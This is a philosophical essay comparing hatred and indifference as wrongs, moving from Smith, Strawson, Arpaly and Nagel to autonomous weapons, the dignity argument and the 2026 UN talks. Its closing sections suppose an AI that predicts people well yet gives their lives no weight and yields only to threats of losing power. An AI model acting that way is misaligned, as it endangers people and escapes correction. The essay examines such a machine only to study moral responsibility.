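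Smith's claim that the insult can matter more than the harm is believable for a trodden hand but not for a death. A widow would accept any amount of contempt from her husband's killer to have her husband back. Disregard of a life could still be a grave wrong, even if it is a small part of what is wrong with a killing. Someone who gives no weight to your life ignores far more than someone who gives no weight to your bruise, though both count you as nothing.

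Smith also observes that we feel less resentment towards a man who tries to harm someone and fails than towards one who succeeds. He calls this an "irregularity" in human feelings, because the two men's intentions were equally criminal and their real demerit is the same. If he is right, the fact that we soon forget about a boot that missed is poor evidence that its owner did nothing wrong.

### Wrongs as messages

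Two American philosophers, Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton, turned this idea into a theory of what wrongdoing is. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), Murphy argues that we resent moral injuries partly because they are messages in which the wrongdoer tells us, in effect, that he counts and we don't. Hampton developed this further in later work. She thought that nobody can lower a person's worth, because all people have it equally and permanently, but that a wrongdoer can damage the acknowledgement of that worth by treating someone as worth less than she is. Philosophers call this an expressive account of wrongs.

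The account makes good sense of apologies. A man who pays for the window he broke has dealt with the harm, but his neighbour may still want to hear him admit that he had no right to break it. The account also helps explain why people care about the verdict even when the defendant is already in prison for life. By convicting him, the court contradicts what his crime implied about the victim.

Messages usually have a sender and an audience, which is a difficulty for this account. A man who kills someone without noticing her sends no message, and if a machine killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to receive one. A defender of the account can answer that actions have meanings the people who perform them never intended. A father who gives one daughter a bicycle and forgets the other's birthday shows something about how much each matters to him, even if he meant nothing by it and the forgotten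 child is too young to notice. In the same way, killing a woman to save a day's work implies that her life is worth less than a day's work, because only then would the killing make sense as a choice.

This answer may be too broad. If an act insults its victim whenever it would be justified only if she mattered less, then every unjustified killing insults its victim. "Insult" may then be just another word for the lack of justification, and we may be counting the same fault twice, once as a killing and again as a message.

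However, disregard and unjustified killing can each occur without the other. A strategic bomber who has an excellent reason to destroy a factory, but would have destroyed it for no reason, shows contempt for the people living beside it even though the raid is permissible. The doctor deceived by a forged label killed her patient with an unjustified injection, but she didn't imply that his life was worthless. When an unjustified killing also shows disregard, it is reasonable to say that the victim has two complaints, though we can't tell from these cases how much the second adds to the first.

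### Caring too little

Nomy Arpaly offers a simpler account that doesn't involve messages. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that a person is to blame for doing wrong when the act comes from ill will or a lack of good will. Someone lacks good will if he isn't moved enough by what makes an act right or wrong. He needn't intend to harm or insult anybody, or believe anything about their worth.

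This makes it easier to explain how people can deserve blame for what they never noticed. In *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg (2023) describe a man who forgets his best friend's birthday because he doesn't care about his friend as he should, and another who plans a weekend of golf with colleagues without considering a visit to his injured daughter in hospital. Neither man decided to neglect anyone, but their failure to care explains what they did, and Gunnemyr and Touborg think this is enough to make them blameworthy.

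Some philosophers object that we can't be to blame for what we don't control, and that nobody chooses to forget. They try to trace the blame to an earlier choice, such as not writing the birthday in a diary. This works when there was such a choice, but less well for the father, who probably never decided to be someone who wouldn't think of his daughter's injury.

Gunnemyr and Touborg add that a person is to blame for a result only if her will was poor in relation to that particular result, so someone can act from malice and still not be to blame for a death she causes. In their main example, Suzy intensely dislikes an elderly couple and breaks their window to upset them. In a tragic version, the husband is so upset that he has a heart attack and dies. If Suzy never wanted anything like that, and cared about the couple's lives as much as she should, they think she is to blame for the broken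 window and the upset but not for the death.

Suppose another passer-by breaks the same window to test his aim. He has nothing against the couple, but he knows that the husband has a weak heart and doesn't care. If the husband dies, this man is to blame for the death, whereas Suzy would not have been, even though she acted from malice. She gave negative weight to the couple's peace of mind but proper positive weight to their lives, while he gave their lives no weight at all. It is therefore a mistake to rank people by whether they hate their victims without also asking how much harm they would do out of hatred.

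Gunnemyr and Touborg ask what people are blameworthy for and set aside how blameworthy they are, so their account doesn't rank malice against indifference when both extend to the victim's life. Arpaly's pair of faults suggests one way to rank them. Someone who wants you dead has ill will and lacks the good will that would have held him back. An indifferent killer has only the second fault. If that is the right way to count, malice is indifference with a worse fault added. People who think indifference is worse have to deny this, usually by claiming that someone who hates you gives you something that an indifferent person withholds.

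### The claim that hatred at least takes notice

In George Bernard Shaw's *The Devil's Disciple*, an 1897 play set during the American Revolution, the minister Anthony Anderson tells his wife, Judith, that indifference is the worst sin towards our fellow creatures, worse than hatred, and calls it "the essence of inhumanity". He is comforting her because she is ashamed of hating a local reprobate called Dick Dudgeon. He goes on to tell her that hate is surprisingly like love, and teases her that she is really fonder of Dick than of him. People often quote Anderson's line about indifference as though it were about atrocities, but Shaw's example is a hatred that may be half affection, so we can't conclude much from it about a man who wants to see somebody dead.

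In a speech at the White House in April 1999, Elie Wiesel, who survived Auschwitz and Buchenwald, argued that indifference is more dangerous than anger or hatred. Anger can be creative, he said, because it may lead someone to write a great poem, and people can fight and denounce hatred. He said that indifference brings no response, and that it always helps the aggressor and never the victim.

Most of the indifferent people in Wiesel's speech are bystanders. One of his examples is the *St. Louis*, a ship full of Jewish refugees that the United States turned back in 1939. Such indifference can be more dangerous than hatred because it is much more common and because a few haters can do little unless many others let them. But this argument is about outcomes, so it doesn't show that a bystander wrongs the victims more than their murderers do, and it doesn't apply to two killers who cause the same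 death.

Wiesel recalled that prisoners in the camps consoled themselves with the belief that the leaders of the free world didn't know what was happening, and would surely have done something if they had. After the war he learned that officials in Washington had known. The discovery couldn't make the camps any worse for the people who had survived them or died there, but he plainly thought it mattered. It meant that the leaders he had thought unaware had been unconcerned, or at best had let other considerations outweigh their concern.

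In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes indifference as a kind of blindness, in which I live as though I were alone in the world and other people were merely functions. A ticket collector, for example, is to me nothing but the collecting of tickets. On his account, hatred can't be blind in this way. The hater wants to be rid of another consciousness that can look at him and judge him, so he must recognise that the other person is free.

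Sartre did not think this recognition made hatred admirable. He called it abstract and negative, and he thought that someone who hates one person really hates everyone through him. He also thought that hatred is bound to fail, because the hater may destroy his enemy but can't undo the fact that his enemy existed and judged him.

Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972) argues that people can be hostile to each other, and even fight to the death, while still respecting each other as people. Nagel holds that whatever we do to someone intentionally should be aimed at him as a subject, and that hostile treatment should respond to something about him that makes it appropriate. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but you shouldn't mock his accent or let the air out of his tyres. A soldier may shoot at an enemy who is shooting at him, because this responds to the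 threat the enemy poses, but he may not attack the enemy's children to demoralise him.

Nagel sets a standard that hostility has to meet, and most malice fails it. The soldier in his example needn't hate anyone. A man who murders a woman because he can't stand her family isn't responding to anything she has done, so despite his hatred he comes no closer to meeting the standard than an indifferent killer does.

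### What the notice is worth

Attention usually matters to us because of what it leads to. You want a driver to see you on the crossing so that he will stop. If he sees you and speeds up, it is no consolation that he saw you. A torturer may follow his victim's feelings more closely than anyone who loves her, because he needs to know what hurts, and the more closely he attends, the worse off she is. On this view, people are owed attention only because their interests are owed weight, and someone who notices them but gives their interests no weight has given them nothing they were owed.

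The claim about hatred is stronger when the hatred is a grievance. Suppose a man means to kill you because he believes you murdered his brother. He treats you as someone who could have acted otherwise and must answer for what you did. If you can prove that you were in another country, he may put down the gun. A killer who wants your land won't care where you were. He might accept a better piece of land, but nothing about your character or history could matter to him.

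Strawson's distinction between two ways of regarding people helps describe the difference. In ordinary relationships we resent, thank and forgive one another. We can also take what he calls the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, cure or avoid. Strawson says you can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him. An unconcerned killer takes an extreme form of this attitude towards everybody in its path. The man with the grievance doesn't, because his fury at you is a way of taking you seriously.

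But much hatred has no such grievance behind it. Aristotle says that anger is always directed at a particular individual, such as Cleon, never at mankind in general, but people can hate a nation or race whose members they have never met. A man who kills a stranger for belonging to the wrong group notices only which group she belongs to. She couldn't save herself by proving that she had done no harm, because he never accused her of any. He has taken no more notice of her as a person than an indifferent killer would.

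Even this man may recognise her humanity, since he must see that she has some standing to lose if he wants to humiliate her. But he can rely on that standing without respecting it. A counterfeiter relies on the value that everyone places on money, and nobody thinks he honours the currency more than a man who has never handled any.

Arguably, hatred also denies the victim's standing more completely than indifference does. The indifferent killer overlooks the reasons that ought to protect her, but the hater, like anyone guided by evil in Nagel's earlier argument, treats those reasons as reasons to attack her, and so doesn't acknowledge her claim even in part.

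So a hater's attention to his victim has some value when he is willing to hear the victim out, and very little otherwise. If he shoots without listening, even the man with the grievance wrongs his victim at least as much as an indifferent killer would. The claim that indifference is worse than hatred is appealing mostly because of cases like Judith's, in which the hatred does no great harm and the person hated might prefer it to being forgotten. We need experiments to find out how people feel about being ignored, but a strong dislike of it would not by itself show that it wrongs them more than hatred does.

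### Four people who move a slab

A building has collapsed, and a woman lies unconscious in the rubble with one hand showing. A slab falls and kills her instantly. She never knows who was operating the crane, and it could have been any of four people.

The rescuer has checked the area with a listening device and is lifting the slab to reach her when a cable that looked sound snaps. The contractor, who is clearing the site for a car park, knows that people are missing but starts work without looking. The foreman sees her hand and carries on, because stopping would cost him a day's pay. The enemy sees her hand, recognises her ring, and drops the slab because he has wanted her dead for years.

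| Who moves the slab | Does he slight her? | What the act implies about her | Quality of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer | No, he meant the opposite | That she is worth saving | Good will |
| Contractor | Yes, by neglect | That her life isn't worth a look | Too little good will, if that is why he didn't look |
| Foreman | Yes, by contempt | That her life is worth less than a day's pay | No effective good will |
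| Enemy | Only if he looks down on her | That her death is desirable | Ill will |

Everyone excuses the rescuer. Aristotle says that we feel calm towards people who intended the opposite of what they did, and Strawson's helper is one of them. The woman's family may be angry with the rescuer at first, but they have no reason to stay angry once they know what he was trying to do.

The contractor is the hardest to judge. "He hadn't realised" is one of the pleas that Strawson lists as reasons not to resent an injury. Michael McKenna and Paul Russell, in their introduction to *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, explain that such pleas aim to show that the person acted without ill will or disregard. The contractor's ignorance shows no ill will, but it doesn't rule out disregard, because he could have looked and had every reason to.

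Smith says that a complete object of resentment must have caused the pain by design, which would exclude the contractor. But he also says that when one man's negligence injures another, we generally share the sufferer's resentment, and that some negligence seems to deserve punishment even if it does no damage. Clearing the rubble of a fallen building without checking for survivors must be this kind of negligence.

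As with the engineer who never looked for the anthill, it matters what the contractor would have done if he had known. If he would have stopped at once, his fault was taking an unjustified risk with her life. If not, he is no better than the foreman. He may even have avoided looking because a body would have held up the work. In his account of complicity, Lillehammer treats wilful ignorance of a wrong in the same way as knowledge of it. He also describes an apathetic form of indifference that can come from laziness or from trauma, which call for different judgements. A contractor who had himself crawled out of the building that morning and was working in a daze would have an excuse that a lazy one lacks.

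All the accounts condemn the foreman for much the same reason. He had the facts and gave her life no weight against a day's pay, or so little that it made no difference. He is the man Smith describes, who sacrifices other people to his convenience, and he comes closest to a pure case of disregard, if there is one.

Some of the accounts don't fit the enemy so well. He has been thinking about the woman for years, and he may see her as a formidable rival. If so, he isn't treating her as unimportant, and he doesn't slight her in Aristotle's sense. An account based entirely on slights would therefore find less wrong with him than with the foreman, which is hard to believe. This suggests that slighting explains only part of what is wrong with treating people badly, and that we need to count ill will separately to explain the rest. Arpaly's and Strawson's accounts both allow for ill will.

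The woman was owed a decision that counted her life in her favour, and the foreman and the enemy both wronged her, as the rescuer did not, by failing to give her one. The foreman has no further fault unless it is worse to be unimportant to someone than to be important to him as a target. The enemy is also at fault for treating the value of her life as a reason to end it, which supports the view that his attitude is worse. But the two men still differ much less from each other than either does from the rescuer, which may be why Strawson saw no need to separate them.

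### A claim to be counted, and the capacity to count

Disregard is a wrong of its own only if the victim had a claim to be given weight. Aristotle includes this condition in his definition of anger as a response to a slight "without justification". For Strawson, resentment rests on a demand for goodwill or regard, and what we may demand depends on our relationship to the other person. For example, a friend who doesn't notice that you are miserable may be failing you, but a stranger on a train isn't.

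The demand for regard is smaller between strangers, but it still exists. People who are about to do something that could kill others have to check whether anyone is in the way, and the more dangerous the work, the more carefully they have to check. The contractor had a duty to notice whether the woman was under the slab, though not whether she was unhappy.

Who the demand covers depends partly on history. Strawson writes that we may feel moral indignation on behalf of "all men", and adds that this is how "we now think". Aristotle, who thought that some people were slaves by nature, would not have agreed. Strawson describes the demands that people actually make on one another, so his account can't prove someone wrong for denying a group's moral status. That takes an argument about the group itself, like those about ants and villagers.

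Victims who die without knowing what happened, like the woman in the rubble, can't resent anyone. But Strawson points out that we react to the quality of people's wills towards others as well as towards ourselves, so her family, or someone who merely reads about her, can be indignant for her. If everyone died at once, nobody would be left to feel indignant. Still, indignation is a response to the foreman's disregard, not part of it, and would be just as appropriate if nobody was there to feel it.

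Disregard also requires an agent who is capable of giving people weight. Strawson separates pleas such as "he hadn't realised", which excuse an act, from pleas such as "he's only a child", which remove the person from the reach of resentment. If a four-year-old climbed into the crane and pulled a lever, the woman would still be killed, but the child wouldn't have disregarded her, even if he had seen her hand and taken no interest in it.

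Smith draws a similar line between objects and animals. We may destroy the instrument that accidentally killed a friend, and feel heartless if we don't, but he calls this an absurd sort of vengeance because the object can't feel anything. He finds it less improper that people put to death a dog or an ox that has killed someone. But an animal can't understand that it is suffering for what it did, or that its victim deserved better, so killing it can't give us what we chiefly want when we resent someone.

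Philosophers disagree about what the capacity has to include. Gary Watson, in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), argues that resentment is a way of addressing a moral demand to someone, so it makes sense only if that person can understand the demand. On this view, it may not make sense to resent a psychopath who is unable to see why other people's lives should matter. Matthew Talbert, in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, argues instead that a psychopath can still judge that his victim's life is no reason to hold back, and that the victim can reasonably protest against that judgement even if he could never see what is wrong with it.

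Talbert's view fits the position of victims better, since a woman who hears a killer decide that her life doesn't matter has something to object to even if he can't be persuaded. But the view still requires a killer who judges reasons and could have weighed hers. A child, animal or machine that can't do this doesn't disregard the woman it kills, though her death may be just as great a loss and the people who let it near her may have disregarded her.

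## Killed by a weapon that has no attitude

A four-year-old who pulls the lever of a crane may kill a woman without disregarding her. Armies are now acquiring machines that may also kill people without disregarding them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. After someone switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some of these weapons don't use AI. A drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot decides when it fires.

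Many people find the idea of dying this way especially disturbing, even though an ordinary airstrike would also kill them. If they are right, being killed by something that can't have any attitude towards you is wrong in a way that neither hatred nor indifference explains.

### The dignity argument

The best-known early statement of this view comes from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he asked governments to suspend the testing, production and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Many of his reasons were practical. For example, he doubted that a machine could tell when a soldier was wounded or surrendering, or judge whether a military gain was worth the expected harm to civilians. But he also asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let these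 weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives overall.

Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force, and in doing so take responsibility for each life lost. A machine can't do this because, in his words, machines "lack morality and mortality". Presumably he meant that a machine can't feel guilt afterwards or fear its own death. He pointed out that we let machines judge whether a ball was out in a match, but that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, because grave decisions about a person call for contact with another person. He thought that if this objection succeeds, no amount of accuracy can justify the weapons. The objection would also protect enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war otherwise allow armies to kill.

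When he presented his report, Heyns warned of "mechanical slaughter", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. His report also mentions a description of the weapons as treating people like vermin, which he said brought to mind a mechanised pesticide. A farmer who sprays his crops wants the insects dead, and an army that releases an autonomous weapon usually wants enemy soldiers dead, whereas the engineer in Hawking's dam example would have been just as happy if the ants had escaped. So the people who use the weapon normally intend to kill, even though the weapon itself has no attitude.

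In later articles Heyns restated the argument in terms of dignity, writing that these weapons reduce people to ones and zeros. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argues that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy, and undermine the principle of human dignity that underlies them, because a machine can't understand what a life is worth. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, added in a 2018 paper on ethics that it matters how people die as well as whether they die, including how someone reached the decision to kill them.

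These statements combine two complaints, that nobody considered the victim and that the machine didn't understand what it was taking away. Either can be true without the other. A soldier who fires by reflex knows what death is but doesn't consider the person he shoots. Officials might instead spend weeks deciding whether to kill one named man, and then send a machine that understands nothing to find him. If either victim can complain that he was ignored, it is the one the soldier shot. The dignity argument is therefore more plausible as a demand that somebody consider the victim than as an objection to what goes on inside the weapon.

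### Respect and the right reasons

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a more exact version of the argument. He starts from Nagel's principle in "War and Massacre" that we should treat even an enemy as a subject, and that he should be able to recognise our attitude and see himself as its object. Sparrow infers that even killing in war requires some relationship between the killer and the person he kills. An autonomous weapon seems to break that relationship, because nobody decides that this particular person should die.

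Sparrow allows that what a weapon expresses depends partly on convention. If most people regard sending machines to hunt human beings as degrading, then an army that knowingly does so expresses something degrading. This makes the argument easier to defend, because it no longer depends on a theory of what goes on in the machine. But it also makes the wrong depend on attitudes that can change. People once thought submarines were a dishonourable way to fight, but have largely got used to them. If they got used to autonomous weapons too, the disrespect might fade without any change in the weapons.

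Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser locate the problem in the machine's reasons instead. In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), they argue that even a machine that made the same choices as a conscientious soldier couldn't make them for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for moral reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopath in the army who isn't cruel but never sees the harm an action would do to someone as a reason against it. They think there would be something wrong with sending him to kill people, even if he obeyed every rule, when a soldier who took killing seriously could go instead.

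The sociopath is unconcerned in this report's sense, because he gives his victim's interests zero weight. Part of our unease about him is surely a fear that he will break the rules when nobody is watching, but we have to set that fear aside if his conduct is the same. The rest of our unease is a judgement about him. On Scanlon's view, the sociopath may do nothing impermissible when he kills a legitimate target, though his attitude reflects badly on him. But it's hard to see how an attitude could reflect badly on a machine that has none. A pedestrian, for example, has no reason to mind that a driverless car doesn't brake out of concern for her.

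Killing someone may require better reasons than stopping for her does. But if so, the complaint is more naturally about the people who sent the machine when they could have sent someone capable of having those reasons.

### Shells, mines and unseen targets

Two of these three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, nevertheless rejected Sparrow's argument in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calling the difference he sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone. A shell may kill a sleeping cook whom nobody on the other side knew about. He can't recognise anyone's attitude towards him, and nobody had one towards him in particular.

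Sparrow's defenders can answer that the crew at least decided to attack that place at that moment, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may leave all of this undecided. This does distinguish autonomous weapons from shells, but not from landmines. Someone who buries a mine doesn't know who will step on it or when, and the mine responds to a child's weight in the same way as a soldier's.

Heyns accepts the comparison and writes that governments banned landmines partly because they thought machines should not have power over life and death. But campaigners for the 1997 ban relied mostly on the number of farmers and children whom mines had killed or maimed, often years after the fighting ended. Five European countries bordering Russia have recently left the treaty because they want mines for their defence, which suggests that public disgust at a weapon does not always keep it banned.

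Even with mines, we can tell respectful uses from disrespectful ones. Suppose one army fences its minefield, puts up warning signs in the local language and keeps a map so it can remove the mines later. Another scatters identical mines over farmland from the air. The mines have no attitude in either case, but only the second army treats the farmers' lives as if they didn't matter. The same may be true of autonomous weapons, which soldiers could confine to a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping or release in a crowded town.

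Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist critical of these weapons, thinks opponents shouldn't rest their case on dignity alone. In "Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity" (2019), she concludes that the weapons can be said to offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She also points out that "dignity" has several meanings, and recommends combining the dignity argument with others, such as the danger that these weapons will make war more likely.

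The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher goes further in a 2016 essay. He warns against stretching "dignity" to cover anything morally troubling, and he doubts that it matters to people under attack whether the threat comes from an autonomous weapon or a crewed aircraft. He is probably right about what they suffer. But the woman in the rubble would have suffered no more from the foreman than from the rescuer, and the foreman still wronged her. So even if the machine's victims are no worse off, somebody may have owed them a decision that they didn't get.

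### Whether a machine without hatred would kill fewer people

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, sees the weapon's lack of feeling as an advantage. He has proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules of war. Human soldiers are frightened and may want revenge for dead friends. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

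Heyns grants part of this. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once to save himself, but a robot could move closer to find out, and shoot only after the stranger had fired at it.

Sparrow thinks the claim is plausible where there are few civilians, as in anti-submarine or air-to-air combat, but not in cities for the foreseeable future. A machine might recognise a white flag, for example, but it would struggle to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. He also denies that matching human soldiers is good enough. A man who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that others typically kill three.

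Some supporters appeal to the wishes of the people at risk. The historian Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, since the people threatening the villagers also decide what options the villagers have. This shows that the villagers don't license an attack by preferring one kind of weapon, but it doesn't show that attackers may ignore that preference.

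Suppose the attack will happen anyway, and human troops would kill thirty villagers while machines would kill twenty. A commander who sends the troops so that somebody will regard the dead as people gives very little weight to ten lives. Jenkins and Purves similarly conclude that sending machines is consistent with respect if it would be permissible to send soldiers and the machines would probably kill fewer civilians.

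That conclusion depends on the attack going ahead either way. Heyns warns that even if fewer people died in each war, total deaths could rise, because governments that don't have to risk their own soldiers may go to war more readily.

A machine that can't hate also can't show mercy. George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because the man was so plainly a fellow creature. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, and an ethical governor might have too. Heyns fears we would lose such acts of compassion if machines that only meet the minimum standard replaced soldiers who can exceed it.

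This would be a serious loss, but it would not be disregard in this report's sense, at least if the man had no claim to be spared. If a machine shot him, he would miss out on a kindness he wasn't owed. And if we count that kindness, we also have to count the soldiers who shoot prisoners, because they too depart from the rules because of what they feel.

### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. An expert group met in March and again from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and agreed on a report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

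The final text gives the dignity argument little support. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version drops references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does affirm that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. This justifies human control as a way to protect people from unlawful attacks, whereas Heyns thought a human should decide even when the machine would obey the law perfectly.

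The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Before it began, three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

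The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments will spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The expert group can recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and urged governments to act on an October resolution in which, by its count, 163 states called for negotiations. Existing humanitarian law still applies to the weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

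In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, which would give the dignity argument some legal force. A system that shoots down missiles could remain legal, but one that targets people would be illegal even if it never made a mistake. A government that cared only about civilian casualties would have less reason to make this distinction, though it might do so because people are harder to classify than missiles.

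### The objective attitude

Strawson's account of the objective attitude suggests that a weapon can't disregard people, so critics have to look for the wrong in whoever sent it. We take this attitude towards people we regard as too young or too disturbed for ordinary relationships. It leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment. Strawson observes that we can also take it towards ordinary adults for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement.

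A present-day weapon has no attitude toward the people it kills. Someone in its path has good reason to fear it, and kicking it might be a relief, but resenting it makes no more sense than resenting a landmine.

It is misleading to say that the weapon takes the objective attitude towards us, even though it treats us as things to detect and hit. A person who takes that attitude holds back from a relationship she could have, and the weapon can't have one. Taking the attitude also doesn't mean disregarding someone. A psychiatrist may see a violent patient as a case to manage, and not reason with him as an equal, but still sit up all night to make sure he comes to no harm.

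Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon has no relationship with the people it kills. This is different from disregard, which is a failure to give weight to their lives, because a machine that could never have a relationship with people might still give their lives great weight. If an autonomous weapon always broke off its attack when it detected a civilian, she would have little to gain from its also being able to have a relationship with her.

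### The dispute over psychopaths

A weapon that matches heat signatures to a template clearly has no attitude toward the people it kills. A machine that understood its victims and didn't care about them would be a harder case, and the closest human comparison is a psychopath. Watson doubts that we can sensibly resent psychopaths, but Talbert thinks we can.

In a later essay, "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Watson separates two kinds of responsibility. On this view, a psychopath's cruelty is really his own, so we can rightly call him vicious. But he isn't accountable to us, and so isn't fully to blame, because he can't recognise that other people have the standing to demand anything of him.

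Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion from psychology in "The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited" (2007). Small children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with her permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths largely failed to make this distinction. Levy infers that they don't understand what is morally wrong with hurting people. A psychopath may see murder as merely forbidden by society, like parking on a double yellow line. If so, Levy thinks, his crimes don't express the contempt they would if he understood why they were wrong.

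The evidence is weaker than it looks. The psychopaths in Blair's study erred by treating conventional rules as moral ones, perhaps to impress the staff. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prison inmates a version of the task and told them how many of the listed acts most people considered morally wrong, so that condemning every act wouldn't help. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the inmates did.

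Talbert's position doesn't depend on the experiments, because he thinks a killer can show contempt without moral understanding. It's enough for the killer to judge that his victim's pain is no reason to stop. A lion makes no judgements about reasons, so Talbert doesn't have to say that it shows contempt.

Suppose that ants do matter, but a mental defect prevents the engineer from ever seeing why. Levy would excuse him because he can't understand what he is doing wrong. On Talbert's view, an ant that could speak would have a good objection to him. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how much we should blame the engineer and the other concerns whether his attitude wrongs the ant.

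### An AI that understands people and gives them no weight

Suppose an AI can predict people accurately. It knows what they fear and could write their pleas for them, but their deaths make no difference to what it does. It would easily pass Blair's test, because it would know which rules people think a teacher can change.

Levy could reply that it knows this only as an anthropologist knows which foods a tribe considers taboo. She can list them without thinking it wrong to eat them. To understand that killing is wrong, on this view, an agent must also feel some pull towards not killing. But that requirement makes complete indifference an excuse, because a man who has never cared about anybody would escape full blame while one who cares slightly about his victims would be open to it.

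Watson can avoid this result by saying that the AI is excused because it is incapable of caring, not because it is indifferent. Many people who don't care about strangers could come to care, which is why we can make demands of them. It's unclear how to apply this to a machine. Engineers might be able to retrain the AI to value human life, but a surgeon might one day be able to do the same for a psychopath, and that wouldn't make the psychopath accountable now. The AI might answer our demands in fluent English and change its plans if we threatened to cut its power, but it would be responding only to the threat, not to the fact that we had made a demand.

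Talbert's view requires less, but the AI must still judge reasons. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a computer's behaviour by attributing purposes to it without making it a moral agent. She suggests that an AI could then be in a similar position to infants and complex animals. She also notes that philosophers usually expect a genuine agent to have deliberated about its intentions and set its own goals.

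Whether an AI that gives human welfare zero weight makes any judgement about us may depend on how it arrives at that weight. One machine might not include anyone's welfare in its calculations. Another might consider whether human lives are a reason to change its plan and conclude that they are not. Talbert could say that the second machine disregards people, while the first is more like a lion that happens to be good at predicting people.

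The AI's behaviour in other situations would provide some evidence. If it takes a longer route to avoid killing its owner but drives over his neighbour, it can evidently count a life as a reason, and it hasn't counted the neighbour's. That resembles the traveller in the parable who saw the injured man and judged him unworthy of concern. If it never treats anybody's life as a reason, we would have trouble telling whether it had judged that a life didn't matter or had made no judgement at all. People in experiments do blame machines, but this doesn't show whether the machines had judged anything.

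On Talbert's view, some future AI could disregard us, while Watson and Levy would treat the same AI as dangerous but not fully to blame. Neither view implies that today's autonomous weapons disregard us.

### The people behind the machine

Alternatively, the disregard may belong to the people who build or deploy the machine. Heyns suggests something like this when he discusses phrases such as "riskless war". A war is riskless only if we ignore the people on the other side, so he thinks the phrase reveals a disregard for those who don't have the technology. A government that describes its use of the weapon this way has that attitude, even though the weapon has none.

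It may be hard to say who is responsible. Heyns lists programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapons and political leaders as candidates. Under existing law, a commander who knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime is liable if he did nothing to prevent it. Heyns asks whether commanders will understand the programming well enough for this rule to apply. He suggests that governments could assign responsibility before using a weapon, divide it among several people, or require recording devices so that investigators can find out what happened.

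In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The programmer can say she warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the officer can say he didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts for himself but is too young to answer for what he does. He concludes that using such weapons is unjust, because the least we owe our enemies is that someone accept responsibility for killing them.

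Even if nobody is responsible for the atrocity itself, someone may be responsible for risking it. An officer who releases a weapon without caring what it attacks resembles the contractor who cleared the rubble without checking for survivors. Not knowing which people it will kill doesn't excuse him. If a weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier once in every 1,000 attacks, and an army expects to use it 20,000 times, anyone who knows these figures can predict about twenty civilian deaths.

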